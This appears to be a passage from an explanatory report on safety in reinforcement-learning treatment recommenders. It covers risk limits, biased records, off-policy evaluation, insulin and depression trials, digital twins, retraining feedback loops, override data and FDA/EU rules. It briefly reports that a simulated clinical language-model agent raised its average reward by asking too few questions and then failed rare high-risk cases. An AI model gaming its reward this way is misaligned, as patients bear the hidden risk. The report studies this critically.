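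Many methods apply the limit to the average risk across all patients. In the example, the best policy under an average limit of 0.5% gives A to 44% of patients and B to the rest. The average benefit is about 6.7, compared with 4 if everyone got B. But treatments are assigned at random, so patients with identical records can face a tenfold difference in risk. A policy can also meet an average limit while exposing a small, vulnerable group to high risk. If 950 patients have a risk of 0.1% and 50 have a risk of 5%, the average is about 0.35%, which is within the limit.

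In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) found a similar problem in simulations. They trained a language model to ask about a simulated patient before choosing an action, in tasks that included adjusting a dose. When they rewarded only the final choice and subtracted a small penalty for each question, the average reward often rose while the model asked too few questions and failed in rare high-risk cases. Their main test set for diagnosis contained only two high-risk cases, which is enough to show that this failure happens but too few to estimate how often.

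Setting the limit for each patient separately is safer, but it still depends on an estimate. The software may not distinguish a patient with an unusual vulnerability from thousands of patients without it. A hard exclusion avoids part of this problem by removing an action before the software scores anything. For example, a drug is excluded if the record shows a severe allergy to it, whatever its estimated benefit. Zhao argues that such exclusions should not be implemented only as large negative rewards, because optimization can trade them off against other rewards.

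Qin, Yu and Wang (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning enhanced Online Adaptive Clinical Decision Support*, use both approaches. Their reward subtracts a penalty for each treatment, and a separate set of rules checks doses, vital signs and forbidden drug combinations before any action goes ahead. The rules can only block dangers that someone has anticipated and that the record shows, so they can't block a drug because of an allergy that nobody entered.

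### What past records can teach

Experimenting with doses on patients would be unethical outside a trial, so most medical reinforcement learning uses old records. Doctors had reasons for the treatments in those records, which can make it hard to separate a treatment's effect from the effect of whatever led the doctor to choose it.

Suppose a drug reduces deaths from 50% to 40% among very ill patients and from 10% to 5% among less ill ones. Doctors give it to 80 of 100 very ill patients and 20 of 100 less ill ones. Of the 100 patients who get the drug, 33 die. Of the 100 who don't, 18 die. The drug helps both groups, but a model without data on how ill the patients were would estimate that it nearly doubles the death rate. Comparing patients of equal severity solves the problem only if the record contains what the doctors saw at the bedside.

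Rare treatments cause a different error. If three patients received an unusual drug and all recovered, its success rate is 100%, and Q-learning will tend to recommend it over a drug that worked in 800 of 1,000 patients. Because the method picks the treatment with the highest estimate, it tends to pick ones whose estimates are too high by chance, and small samples produce the most extreme estimates.

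Batch-constrained Q-learning, which Qin and colleagues use, considers only actions that doctors took often enough in similar patients. This removes most of the flukes, but it also prevents the software from discovering good treatments that few doctors use. Because the method treats common practice as acceptable, the prescribing cascade from amlodipine to a diuretic could pass the filter.

The AI Clinician, from 2018, is the best known of the systems that learn from intensive-care records how to dose fluid and vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure) for sepsis. It divided each patient's stay into four-hour steps, treated each combination of doses as an action and rewarded survival. Its developers reported that mortality was lowest when doctors gave the doses the software would have recommended.

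That pattern is weak evidence that the software's doses were better. Doctors may have matched those doses most often in straightforward cases, where patients were likely to survive anyway. Zhao sees the same weakness in sepsis research generally, and a larger database doesn't remove it.

### Scoring a policy before anyone uses it

Off-policy evaluation estimates how well a new policy would perform from records of patients whom doctors treated their own way. One method, importance sampling, gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembles what the new policy would have chosen. Each decision contributes a ratio, and the patient's weight is the product of all of them:

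weight = product of (probability that the new policy takes this action / probability that doctors take it)

The estimate is the average, over all patients, of weight times total reward. If doctors halve the dose in 50% of cases and the new policy always halves it, patients whose doctors halved the dose get a weight of 2, and the others get 0.

This estimate works for one decision but can become unreliable over many. Three days in intensive care at four-hour steps contain 18 decisions. If doctors choose the policy's action half the time, only about 1 patient in 262,000 receives it at every step. If they choose it 90% of the time, about 15% of patients do. The estimate therefore becomes less reliable as a policy departs further from what doctors already do, and is least reliable for policies expected to bring a large improvement.

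Other methods train a second model to predict the reward that the new policy would earn. This makes the estimates steadier, but they then depend on that model. Zhao recommends comparing several methods, but warns that methods that agree can still share the same false assumptions about the records.

*The impact of temporal resampling on the safety of clinical reinforcement learning* (Frost, Vaidya and Harris, 2026) shows how a seemingly harmless step in preparing the data can distort both the policy and its evaluation. Doctors act at irregular times, but most algorithms expect regular steps, so researchers usually group the records into equal blocks of time, as 43 of the 50 studies reviewed in the paper did. This hides changes within a block. For example, if glucose is 50 mg/dL at one o'clock and 190 at three, the four-hour average is 120, which looks healthy.

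Time blocks can also make cause and effect appear reversed. Suppose a nurse measures high glucose and raises the insulin ten minutes later, within the same block. Researchers often pair each treatment with readings from the previous block so that the software doesn't use later readings to explain it. The high reading then appears to be a result of the extra insulin. In real intensive-care records, this reversal affected more than 70% of cases where a glucose reading prompted an insulin change.

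Frost and colleagues then ran a simulated trial with 30 virtual patients from a diabetes simulator that the FDA accepts as a substitute for animal studies. A separate program simulated a competent clinician to generate the training data. The team trained three algorithms on the data with its original timings and on resampled versions, then had each one dose the virtual patients at irregular intervals.

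When trained on data grouped into four-hour blocks, every algorithm did worse than the simulated clinician, and up to 60% worse than the same algorithm trained on the original timings. Off-policy evaluation on the blocked data did not detect this and predicted returns 1.5 to 3 times better than the policies achieved. On the original timings, the two algorithms designed to improve on past treatment beat the simulated clinician, and the evaluation was reasonably accurate. This suggests that the poor results came more from the data preparation than from reinforcement learning itself.

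The simulator spaced decisions randomly, whereas real doctors act faster when a patient gets worse, so the size of the effect in a hospital could be quite different. Four-hour blocks are nevertheless standard in sepsis research. Only three of the 50 studies had tested their policy prospectively in people, so few researchers could have found out that a favorable estimate was wrong.

### Insulin trials in hospital

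RL-DITR is one of the systems that reached patients. Wang and colleagues trained it on the records of 12,981 hospital patients with type 2 diabetes. A patient model predicts how glucose will respond to each dose, and the policy learns from those predictions. Training also pulls the policy toward the doses doctors gave, to keep its advice within a familiar range.

The predictions missed the actual glucose by an average of 2.13 mmol/L on held-out patients, so a predicted 5.5 could easily turn out to be 3.4, which is too low. The doses were better, differing from an expert panel's by an average of 1.18 units on 40 past patients, compared with 0.95 for senior doctors, 1.27 for doctors with four to seven years of experience and 1.46 for junior doctors.

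The researchers then gave the system to the doctors of 16 inpatients for up to five days. The doctors could reject any dose it recommended but adopted 90.2%. Mean glucose fell from 11.1 to 8.6 mmol/L. Time in the target range rose from 61.4% on the first day to 85.5% on the last, while time below the range barely changed (1.2% and 1.3%). No patient had a severe episode of low glucose.

These are good results, but every patient got the software. They were all in a ward that specializes in glucose control, with standard meals and seven finger-prick tests a day, and many would probably have improved under any competent doctor.

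Ying and colleagues ran a more convincing test of an insulin tool from the same Shanghai hospital. They randomized 149 inpatients at three hospitals to five days of dosing, either by the tool with a doctor's approval or by senior endocrinologists. Patients spent 76.4% of the time in the target range with the tool and 73.6% with the endocrinologists. The difference of 2.7 points had a 95% confidence interval from −2.7 to 8.0, which ruled out the 6-point disadvantage the researchers had set as their margin. Time with slightly low glucose was about the same (3.3% and 3.1%), and neither group had a severe episode.

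Matching senior specialists is a demanding standard, and a tool that meets it could be more valuable in a ward that has no senior specialist. But the trial didn't test that, and it excluded people with severe heart, liver or kidney disease, for whom insulin is harder to dose. Doctors adopted 752 of the tool's 760 recommendations, so the results mostly reflect its unedited advice.

Other insulin tools have also done well in trials with clinicians. *Transparency and Validity of Artificial Intelligence Applications in Pediatric Diabetes* summarizes a 2020 trial in type 1 diabetes that compared automated dose advice with physicians' adjustments and found nearly equal time in range (50.2% versus 51.6%). Ying and colleagues also cite a trial of d-Nav, an app that adjusts insulin every one to four weeks. Health professionals who used it achieved better glucose control than those who worked without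 it.

Not all of this should be credited to reinforcement learning. *Clinical Effectiveness, Safety, and Implementation of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Insulin Management Systems* points out that "AI-assisted" covers very different methods. Insulin is also an unusually favorable case because its main benefit and its main side effect show up in the same frequent measurement, whereas amlodipine's effects on blood pressure and ankle swelling need separate checks over weeks.

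### A trial in depression

Antidepressants are a harder test, because they take weeks to work and patients often have to try several. In *Artificial Intelligence in Depression–Medication Enhancement (AID-ME)* (2025), Benrimoh, Whitmore and colleagues randomized 47 clinicians at nine sites in Canada and the United States. One group used software with two main parts. A neural network, trained on data from 9,042 patients in earlier studies, estimated the chance of remission on each of ten antidepressants or combinations. A decision tree based on Canadian guidelines then suggested next steps at each visit, according to the current treatment and whether symptoms had improved. The control group received the same guideline training and patient questionnaires, but not the software's analysis.

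After up to 12 weeks, 12 of 42 patients in the software group (28.6%) were in remission, compared with none of 19 in the control group (P = 0.01). The P value depends heavily on the absence of remissions in the control group. Benrimoh and colleagues would have expected about 10% of the control patients, or roughly two people, to recover. With two remissions in that group, the same test would have given a P value of about 0.19. The test also assumes that patients' results are independent, although patients of the same clinician may have similar outcomes.

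The adverse events are hard to interpret. The 48 patients in the software group reported 89 (1.9 each), and the 19 in the control group reported 51 (2.7 each). The lower rate in the software group could reflect better-chosen drugs or less time in which to report problems, since 68% of that group completed the 12 weeks, compared with 86% of the control group. All three serious adverse events occurred in the software group. Site investigators judged them unrelated to the software, and three events distributed at random among the 67 patients would all fall in the larger group about 36% of the time.

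It is also unclear whether the neural network contributed much. Clinicians opened its results at 67% of first visits, 7% of second visits and almost none after that, whereas they opened the decision tree at 47% to 80% of visits throughout. The network could make only an initial prediction and couldn't adapt when a drug failed. It was trained to predict remission and didn't estimate side effects. If the software improved the later adjustments, it probably did so through the decision tree, which is a relatively simple set of rules.

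The trial ended early because funding ran out, and many of the researchers worked for or held shares in Aifred Health, the company that made the software. Benrimoh and colleagues call for a larger replication by independent investigators.

### Digital twins

A digital twin is a simulation of a patient that predicts how the patient's condition would change under each possible treatment. The patient model in RL-DITR is a simple version. A policy can try a dangerous dose on the twin and learn from the result without hurting anyone.

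Qin and colleagues tested their 2025 system entirely on invented patients, each with ten measurements, such as blood pressure and oxygen level, and five possible treatments. A follow-up paper, *Treatment Response Optimized Clinical Decision Support AI System via Digital Twin Simulation* (Qin, Sood and colleagues, 2026), added records of 587 people with ovarian cancer. In both systems, five neural networks estimate the value of each treatment. If their estimates for any treatment vary by more than about 20% of the average, the software requests an expert's opinion. This is a sensible way to find unfamiliar cases, though networks trained on the same records can all make the same mistake.

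On the ovarian cancer data, the 2026 system scored 33.26, compared with 14.06 for the best alternative method. These results come from simulated patients, using a twin trained on the same records, and no real patient was treated on the system's advice. The score is also hard to interpret as a health benefit. The paper defines the reward as 1 when a patient becomes tumor-free and 0 otherwise, so a score of 33 would require about 40 successful treatments in a row, while the real patients had about four treatments each.

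The reward for ovarian cancer does not account for side effects, a serious omission in chemotherapy. The safety rules the paper lists for these patients check age, general fitness, cancer stage and tumor status, but not drug toxicity. All five methods compared complied with these rules 100% of the time, including one that scored only 1.58, so compliance shows little about whether the treatment was good.

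More accurate predictions also don't always lead to better treatment choices. In a simulated cancer example, *DT²* (2026) compared digital twins trained only to predict the patient's course with twins trained to rank five treatment plans correctly. The twins trained to rank plans chose better ones, even though their predictions were about 2% less accurate.

In the 2026 ovarian cancer tests, the software referred 39.9% of cases for an expert's opinion, which would be a heavy workload in a clinic. A model trained on past outcomes stood in for the expert, so the tests show how often the software would refer cases but not whether a doctor's answer would improve the treatment. The system then uses the answers to update its networks, so it is not a locked model.

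## Changing the recommender after deployment

The doctor of the 70-year-old with swollen ankles can quickly lower the amlodipine dose, but changing what the recommender advises for every later patient is slower and riskier. Someone has to decide whether to update the model, how often, and with which data. Choosing the data is the hardest part, because the model's earlier advice has already shaped them.

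### Locked models, scheduled updates and continual learning

A locked model doesn't change between releases, so a hospital can test it once and know it is still running the same software. But patients, drugs and record systems continue to change. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* (Challen, Denny and colleagues, 2019) describes a model for predicting acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function, that gave more false alarms as the condition became less common. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), one hospital temporarily switched off its sepsis alerts during the first wave of COVID-19 because alert patterns had shifted so much.

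Models' performance declines at different rates. *Prediction of antimicrobial resistance from MALDI-TOF mass spectra using machine learning* found that models for predicting antibiotic resistance lost accuracy within 6 to 12 months, possibly because the bacteria had changed. *Moving beyond the benchmarks* cites a study of four models across 1.83 million records, in which performance declined gradually over two and a half years, most noticeably at one year.

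Scheduled updates are the usual remedy. The maker collects new data, retrains the model, tests it and releases a new version, perhaps twice a year. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* tested this on six years of emergency-department records. It measured the AUC, the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient who was admitted to hospital than to one who wasn't. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Half-yearly retraining raised the average AUC slightly, from 0.875 with no updates to 0.893, and quarterly retraining did no better, at 0.892.

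The main advantage of retraining on a schedule is that people can examine each version before it reaches patients. This review is necessary because changes to a model can degrade its performance and introduce bias, as *MLHOps* (2023) warns. The paper also cites a case where retraining improved the diagnosis of pneumothorax, a collapsed lung.

Continual learning removes most of the delay because the software adjusts itself as new cases arrive, which is attractive when conditions change quickly. To limit how much each update changes the system, the 2025 design from Qin and colleagues updates only the last two layers of the network that simulates the patient. It also smooths critical parameters by keeping 99% of the old average and adding 1% of the new value at each update. One unusual batch of patients therefore has little effect, but if every batch contains the same error, 100 updates absorb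 about 63% of it (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). The system also stores up to 10,000 cases that experts have checked and up to 50,000 that its own models have labeled, so a mistaken prediction could return as training data.

Challen and colleagues also warn that software that learns by trial and error might try dangerously large doses of heparin, a blood thinner, to test whether they work faster. This danger is still hypothetical in medicine.

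Neither kind of updating works well after a sudden change in practice. If regulators withdraw a drug for safety reasons, a programmer can edit a rule-based system the same day. A learned model, as Challen and colleagues point out, has no records from after the withdrawal to retrain on, and it may keep recommending the drug. The simplest solution is to add a hard exclusion for the drug, which doesn't require retraining.

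### When a successful warning looks wrong

Suppose a recommender warns doctors that certain patients have a 20% risk of a serious fall if they start a blood-pressure drug at the usual dose, and suppose the warning is correct. Doctors act on 80% of the warnings by starting with a lower dose, which cuts the risk to 5%. They ignore the other 20%. Of 1,000 flagged patients, 40 of the 800 on the lower dose fall, and so do 40 of the 200 on the usual dose:

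(80% × 5%) + (20% × 20%) = 8%

Without the warnings, 200 patients would have fallen, so the warnings prevented 120 falls. But in the records, patients of this kind now fall 8% of the time.

Naive retraining doesn't account for doctors having acted on the old predictions, so it lowers the predicted risk from 20% to 8%, as if the warnings had been exaggerated. If the software warns only about risks above 10%, the warnings stop. Doctors return to the usual dose, and the share of these patients who fall rises back to 20%. The next round of retraining would restore the warnings, and the cycle could repeat. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) notes that the effects of this kind of feedback loop may become visible only after a model has been in use for some time.

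*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) analyzes the problem mathematically. Replacing a risk score that already influences treatment causes miscalibration, meaning predicted risks no longer match real ones. The paper also shows that performance can worsen even when the model-fitting procedure improves. The falls example suggests why, since a better procedure would only estimate the misleading 8% more precisely.

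Recording which warnings doctors acted on helps, because the 200 patients on the usual dose still fell at a rate of 20%, which is the rate the model should predict. But doctors don't ignore warnings at random. If the warnings they ignored were mostly for patients who looked steady on their feet, and those patients had a true risk of 12%, the retrained model would predict 12% for everyone.

Withholding the warning from a random 5% of flagged patients would remove that bias, but more patients would fall. Of 1,000 flagged patients, 50 would get no warning, and about 10 of them would fall instead of 4. This would give only a rough estimate of the fall rate without a warning, 20% give or take 11 percentage points. Adam, Chang and colleagues (2020), in *Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare*, doubt that clinics would accept randomized decisions, because two similar patients could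 get different predictions. Introducing the software at some clinics before others is probably easier to defend, and it also produces a comparison group.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2022), in *Real-world usage diminishes validity of Artificial Intelligence tools*, simulated retraining a model on records that its own warnings had changed, using data on 130,000 intensive-care patients from two hospital systems. They divided the records into ten periods, trained a model to predict death on one period and simulated its use in the next. Where the model correctly predicted death, they changed a fraction of the records to show that the patient survived, as if the warning had led to successful treatment. They then retrained the model on the altered records and repeated the process.

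In one database, the researchers assumed that only 5% of correct predictions prevented a death, but the AUC still fell from 0.82 to 0.74 after one retraining. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, specificity, the share of survivors the model correctly leaves unflagged, fell from 0.44 to 0.27. False alarms therefore rose from 560 to 730 per 1,000 survivors. The retrained models also tended to underestimate risk, as in the falls example. According to ACP Internist, the model in the version published in 2023 lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity after one retraining.

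Successful treatment may not explain all of this. Vaid and colleagues also assumed that doctors would neglect some patients whom the model considered safe, so they relabelled as deaths 1% of the patients it had correctly predicted would survive. If 10% of patients die, that adds about 4 deaths per 1,000 patients, all among those who looked healthiest. This is roughly as many deaths as the model prevents at the 5% setting. Raising the share of deaths prevented from 5% to 50% increased the average loss of specificity only from 20% to 31%. The results are good evidence that retraining on altered records is risky, but they don't show how much of the damage comes from the model helping to prevent deaths.

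One model can also distort the data used to train another. In a second simulation, the hospital first used a model that predicted acute kidney injury, and developers later trained a new model to predict death. Of the 1,074 deaths in the new model's training data, 404 were linked to kidney injury. When the first model's warnings prevented some of those deaths, the new model's specificity fell from 0.63 to 0.58 at the 5% setting and to 0.54 at the 50% setting. A company building a falls model could therefore train it on data distorted by another company's blood-pressure recommender without knowing the hospital used one.

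Vaid and colleagues tried two corrections: marking the patients whose care a prediction had changed, and removing them from the data. Both helped only partly. Many hospitals couldn't apply either one because their records don't show which predictions changed a patient's care.

### When a wrong prediction comes true

A feedback loop can also make a bad model look accurate. Challen and colleagues give the example of a system that predicts a poor outlook for certain cancer patients. Doctors then offer these patients palliative care instead of treatment that might cure them, the patients die, and the deaths appear to confirm the prediction.

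Adam and colleagues simulated this with 31,269 intensive-care stays, about 10% of which ended in death. Their model initially predicted death for 20% of survivors. Whenever the simulated doctor trusted a wrong prediction of death, the simulation recorded the patient as dead. Out of 1,000 patients, 100 would die and the model would wrongly predict death for 180 of the 900 survivors. If the doctor trusted every prediction, the records used for the next update would contain 280 deaths, and the model's errors would account for nearly two-thirds of them.

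When clinicians fully trusted the model, the share of survivors it wrongly flagged rose with each update. With a logistic regression, the AUC stayed stable because the model flagged more patients but still ranked them in roughly the same order, so anyone monitoring only the AUC would have missed the problem.

The simulation also compared locked models with learning ones. Without feedback, a model updated every year did much better than one trained on the earliest records and never changed, but with feedback the unchanged model did better. The worst way to update was a single small learning step on the newest batch of patients, which is close to how a continual learner works. Refitting on all the data, including records from before deployment, slowed the damage. Refitting on the latest year alone was among the worst methods, although earlier research had recommended it for adapting to a new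 record system.

The feedback loop was slower when doctors trusted the predictions less, because each prediction they rejected left one record uncorrupted. Removing every flagged patient from the new data before retraining worked almost as well as a perfect correction that removed only the false deaths. In a treatment recommender, however, this would discard data on the patients about whom doctors most need new evidence.

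Adam and colleagues describe their study as a worst-case analysis. It makes the extreme assumption that the patient dies whenever a clinician trusts a false prediction of death. Mistaken advice about a blood-pressure drug would rarely be fatal, so the feedback loop should usually be weaker and slower.

van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, show that the problem doesn't depend on mistaken predictions. Their example is palliative radiotherapy for patients with end-stage cancer. A hospital wants to treat fewer of them, so it builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast the tumor grows, and treats only those with the best outlook. But fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws it from the patients who benefit most.

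In a hypothetical example, radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 20% to 40% for fast-growing tumors and has no effect on slow-growing ones, where survival is 60%. A hospital has 100 patients with each type and used to treat them all. When it stops treating the fast-growing tumors, 20 more of those patients die within six months. The survival gap between the groups widens from 20 to 40 points, so the model distinguishes survivors from non-survivors better, and its AUC rises from 0.60 to 0.71.

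AUC can therefore rise after deployment even though the model is harming patients, or fall even though it is helping them. Whether a change in AUC reflects harm or benefit depends on whom the hospital treated before deployment and how it uses the predictions. Van Amsterdam and colleagues work through eight cases.

| How doctors use the prediction | Treatment before the model | If the AUC rises | If the AUC falls |
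|---|---|---|---|
| Treat high-risk patients | No one | Harm | Benefit |
| Treat high-risk patients | Everyone | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | No one | Benefit | Harm |
| Treat patients with a good outlook | Everyone | Harm | Benefit |

The falls example matches the first row. The warnings prevent falls among flagged patients, which brings their fall rate closer to everyone else's and lowers the AUC. A rule that automatically retrains the model whenever its AUC drops would undo the benefit of the warnings.

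The table assumes a model that sorts patients into two groups and a hospital that previously treated everyone alike. Most hospitals already varied treatment between patients, so they can't look up their own case in it. The table still shows that accuracy after deployment doesn't measure benefit, and that hospitals need to compare patients' outcomes with and without the software.

van Amsterdam and colleagues also prove that, in this setup, a model whose predicted risks match reality both before and after deployment is useless for treatment decisions. If the flagged patients had still fallen at a rate of 20%, the prediction would have stayed accurate because nobody had prevented any falls.

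### What acceptances and overrides can teach

Clinicians' acceptances and overrides are convenient training data because they arrive at once and the software can log them automatically. But counting each acceptance as a vote for the advice and each override as a vote against it ignores the clinician's reasons. If the recommender proposes switching the 70-year-old from amlodipine to valsartan, for example, the doctor might reject the proposal for any of several reasons, which call for different responses.

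| Reason for the override | Example | What to change |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendation | Valsartan can raise potassium, and the patient's is already high | The model or its exclusions |
| Patient's preference | The patient would rather put up with mild swelling than change tablets | Nothing, beyond noting the preference |
| Missing data | The patient once fainted on valsartan, but only another hospital's records show it | The patient's record |
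| Haste | The doctor closed the window to finish the visit | Perhaps the timing or design of the prompt |

If developers count every override of a valsartan recommendation as an error, retraining will make the model less likely to recommend valsartan for similar patients, which is justified only when the recommendation was wrong. Asking doctors for a reason when they override helps, but a doctor in a hurry may click the first one on the list.

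Acceptances can mislead developers even more. Suppose that 80% of a recommender's advice is right, and that clinicians accept all of the right advice and 60% of the wrong advice:

80% + (60% × 20%) = 92%

The agreement rate of 92% makes the recommender look better than it is. If developers retrain it by treating all accepted advice as correct, about 13% of the training answers (12 of 92) will be wrong. Retraining then reinforces the errors that clinicians missed because of automation bias.

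The agreement rate also rises as clinicians become less careful. If they accept 90% of the wrong advice, the agreement rate reaches 98%, although the advice is no better. Clinicians also sometimes reject good advice. If they reject 10% of it in the original example, the agreement rate falls to 84%, and half of the overrides are mistakes.

High adoption is weak evidence of accuracy. In the Shanghai team's randomized insulin trial, doctors adopted 99% of the tool's recommendations, but the better evidence that the doses were good is that patients' glucose stayed in range.

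Better labels take more work to collect. Pharmacists or specialists could review a random sample of cases, including accepted ones, without knowing what the software advised or what the doctor chose. In a small share of visits, doctors could also enter their own plan before seeing the advice. Patient outcomes help too, but they only show how the patient did on the treatment they received. If the doctor keeps the patient on amlodipine, nobody finds out how the patient would have done on valsartan.

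Zhao recommends recording how the software presented its advice and how long clinicians took to respond. An acceptance after two seconds is probably weak evidence that the advice was right. Zhao also wants studies to state how they analyze overrides and whether the recommendations changed what clinicians wrote in the record, since notes that repeat the software's reasoning would corrupt the training data in another way.

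### Responding to side-effect reports in stages

Suppose a hospital's recommender often proposes raising amlodipine from 5 mg to 10 mg when blood pressure stays high, and several patients over 75 have fallen after following that advice. The hospital shouldn't wait for a new model before it acts, and the maker shouldn't retrain the model on a handful of unchecked reports. A staged response lets people take quick, reversible steps early and slower ones once they have better evidence. The hospital and the maker should agree on who decides what before the first patient uses the system. One reasonable division of responsibilities is this:

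| Stage | Action | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the patient | Lower, stop or replace the drug, and report the event | The treating clinician, with the patient |
| Look for a pattern | Compare the reports with the number expected | The hospital's medication-safety team, and the maker across hospitals |
| Restrict or suspend | Turn off the advice for some patients or for everyone | The hospital's clinical safety lead locally, and the maker for all sites |
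| Update | Correct the rule, the data feed or the model | The maker, with clinicians who have reviewed the cases |
| Test silently | Run the new version on live records without showing its advice | The hospital and the maker together |
| Release | Start with a few clinics, then expand | The hospital's governance committee, and the regulator where the law requires review |
| Go back | Restore the earlier version | The safety lead on duty, using criteria set in advance |

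A pattern exists when a problem occurs more often than it would have anyway. If about 2% of similar patients have a serious fall in three months, a group of 200 should have about 4. Chance alone would produce 12 or more falls in fewer than one in 1,000 such groups. But a team that checks hundreds of combinations of drug and symptom will find some striking results by chance, so it should look for the same excess in new patients or at another hospital. A low count may only mean that few people reported anything.

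The hospital can act on weaker evidence when it restricts the advice than when it changes the model, because a restriction is easy to reverse. But turning off the whole recommender would also remove correct advice, and some patients' blood pressure would stay high for longer. Here the hospital could block only the increase to 10 mg in patients over 75 and tell doctors why.

Before retraining a recommender, its maker has to find out what went wrong. *PRIME 2.0*, a checklist for AI in heart imaging, recommends identifying the precise cause of a decline in performance first, and repeating every pre-deployment test after a change. Sometimes the cause is outside the model. *Open questions and research gaps for monitoring and updating AI-enabled tools* points out that a change in a hospital's information system, such as a revised data standard, can introduce errors that people should fix directly.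 For example, if standing blood pressure readings have stopped reaching the recommender, retraining would only adjust it to work without a measurement it needs.

If the model does need retraining, clinicians should first check each case in the new data to establish whether the patient took the higher dose, whether the drug probably caused the fall, and whether the doctor was following the software's advice. ACP Internist reports that Vaid and colleagues recommend that developers also simulate their updating strategy at each site before using it there. The simulation could reveal a cycle like the one in the falls example.

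In a silent test, the new version processes current patients' records but nobody sees its advice. The team can check whether it still recommends the higher dose for frail patients, whether it crashes on missing data, and how often it disagrees with the old version. A silent test can't show how doctors will react to the new advice. It also provides little evidence that the advice is better for patients, because their outcomes during the test reflect treatment that doctors chose with the old software. Finding out whether patients do better requires a controlled release, ideally with some clinics starting later than others.

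Zhao recommends monitoring the software's proposed actions, overrides, data quality, and outcomes overall and by patient group after release, and responding to any material change with a review, a rollback or a new prospective evaluation. The criteria for these responses should be set before release, because a team that has spent months on an update will be reluctant to withdraw it. A rollback also brings back the original fault, so the restriction on the 10 mg dose must be reinstated at the same time.

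Changing a deployed recommender takes staff and money. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine rewards new models and has no systematic science of maintaining them. A small hospital will probably depend on the maker for most stages of this work, but it should keep the ability to turn the advice off.

### The rules on planned changes

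FDA normally has to review significant changes to software that counts as a medical device. A predetermined change control plan lets FDA review certain changes in advance. FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (August 2025), says a plan should describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and implementing them, and their likely impact. According to the previous edition (2024), the methods section covers data management, retraining, performance evaluation and update procedures.

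Once FDA has authorized a plan, the maker can release changes that follow it without another submission. According to Ballard Spahr's *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, these changes can be automatic or manual, and can apply everywhere or only at particular sites. They must stay within the device's intended use. The consultancy StarFish Medical explains that the maker generally needs a new submission if it departs from the plan, and that the label must tell users that the plan exists and what has changed under it.

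FDA's 2019 discussion paper, which proposed these plans, gives the example of software that monitors intensive-care patients. A plan could let the maker retrain the software to produce fewer false alarms while keeping its sensitivity. The plan would not cover a new claim that the software predicts a patient's deterioration 15 minutes ahead. A similar plan for a blood-pressure recommender might allow yearly retraining on reviewed cases, but not adding a new class of drug.

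A plan solves the feedback problem only if its tests account for what clinicians did. In the falls example, the retrained model predicts a risk of 8%, which matches the rate in the latest records. It would pass a calibration test on those records, but using it would cause the falls to return. A better plan would require the maker to track which warnings doctors acted on and to estimate what the risk would be without a warning.

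These plans have mostly covered new versions that makers prepare and release, rather than software that learns continuously. In November 2024, an FDA official told an advisory committee that the agency had not yet authorized any adaptive AI device, according to Healthcare Dive. The plans also don't apply to decision support that US law exempts from device regulation, so a hospital could receive a retrained version of an exempt recommender without FDA having reviewed either version.

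The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, takes a similar approach to planned changes. Its high-risk category includes AI medical devices that need an assessment by an outside body, so the category's requirements will cover many treatment recommenders, though they don't apply to these devices yet. Under Article 43, a substantial modification requires a new assessment. If a system continues to learn after release, changes that the maker specified at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation don't count as substantial.

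Article 15 of the Act also addresses feedback loops explicitly. It requires makers of systems that continue to learn to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence future inputs. On a narrow reading, that wouldn't cover a locked model that its maker retrains once a year, even though Vaid and colleagues found the damage with that kind of periodic retraining. Article 10 partly closes this gap by requiring makers to examine their training data for biases that could affect health and safety, especially where a system's outputs influence its future inputs.

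## The clinician's power to override

Makers and regulators examine a recommender when it is new or has changed, but a clinician can examine every recommendation it makes. The clinician's power to override is often the patient's last safeguard against a wrong recommendation.

### What counts as an override

Rejecting or changing a recommendation is an override, and so is proceeding despite an alert. Other responses can look the same in a software log. Suppose the recommender proposes switching the 70-year-old from amlodipine to 160 mg of valsartan.

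| Response | Example | Is it an override? |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | The doctor reads the proposal and keeps the patient on amlodipine | Yes |
| Modify | The doctor prescribes valsartan, but at 80 mg | Yes, though the doctor accepts the choice of drug |
| Ignore | The doctor never reads the proposal | No, because the doctor made no decision about it |
| Postpone | The doctor waits for a potassium result | Not yet |
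| System defers | The software finds the case too unusual and proposes nothing | No, because there is nothing to override |

The record shows the patient still taking amlodipine whether the doctor rejects, ignores or postpones the proposal. But a rejection suggests a problem with the advice, an unread proposal suggests a problem with how the software displays it, and a postponement suggests that a test result is missing. Developers who use overrides as training data need to know which of these happened.

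For a system to defer to a clinician, its software has to identify the case as difficult. Qin and colleagues' ovarian cancer system identified about 40% of test cases this way. An override depends on the clinician noticing the problem, so it can catch errors when the software's uncertainty estimate is low.

### What makes the power usable

Almost every recommender has some way for clinicians to reject its advice, but whether they can do so in practice depends on their knowledge, time and authority, and on having a workable alternative.

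To override a recommendation well, a clinician needs information the software lacks or the ability to spot a flaw in its reasoning. A doctor who knows that valsartan can raise potassium will check the patient's last blood test before agreeing to the switch. Clinicians may lose this knowledge if software makes most of the routine choices. AMA's *AI Usage Among Doctors Doubles as Confidence in Technology Grows* (2026) reports that 88% of physicians surveyed were concerned about losing skills, particularly those with ten years or less in practice.

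Clinicians who have little time to question a recommendation often have little authority to override it. Holm, Stanton and Bartlett (2021), in *A New Argument for No-Fault Compensation in Health Care*, imagine a junior doctor in a busy emergency department who sees a patient with chest pain. Department guidelines tell her to use an AI system that she believes is more accurate than the average cardiologist. It gives a 76% chance of one condition, 13% of another and 11% for a range of rarer ones. She treats the most likely condition, which fits the symptoms. But the patient has one of the rarer conditions, for which the treatment is dangerous.

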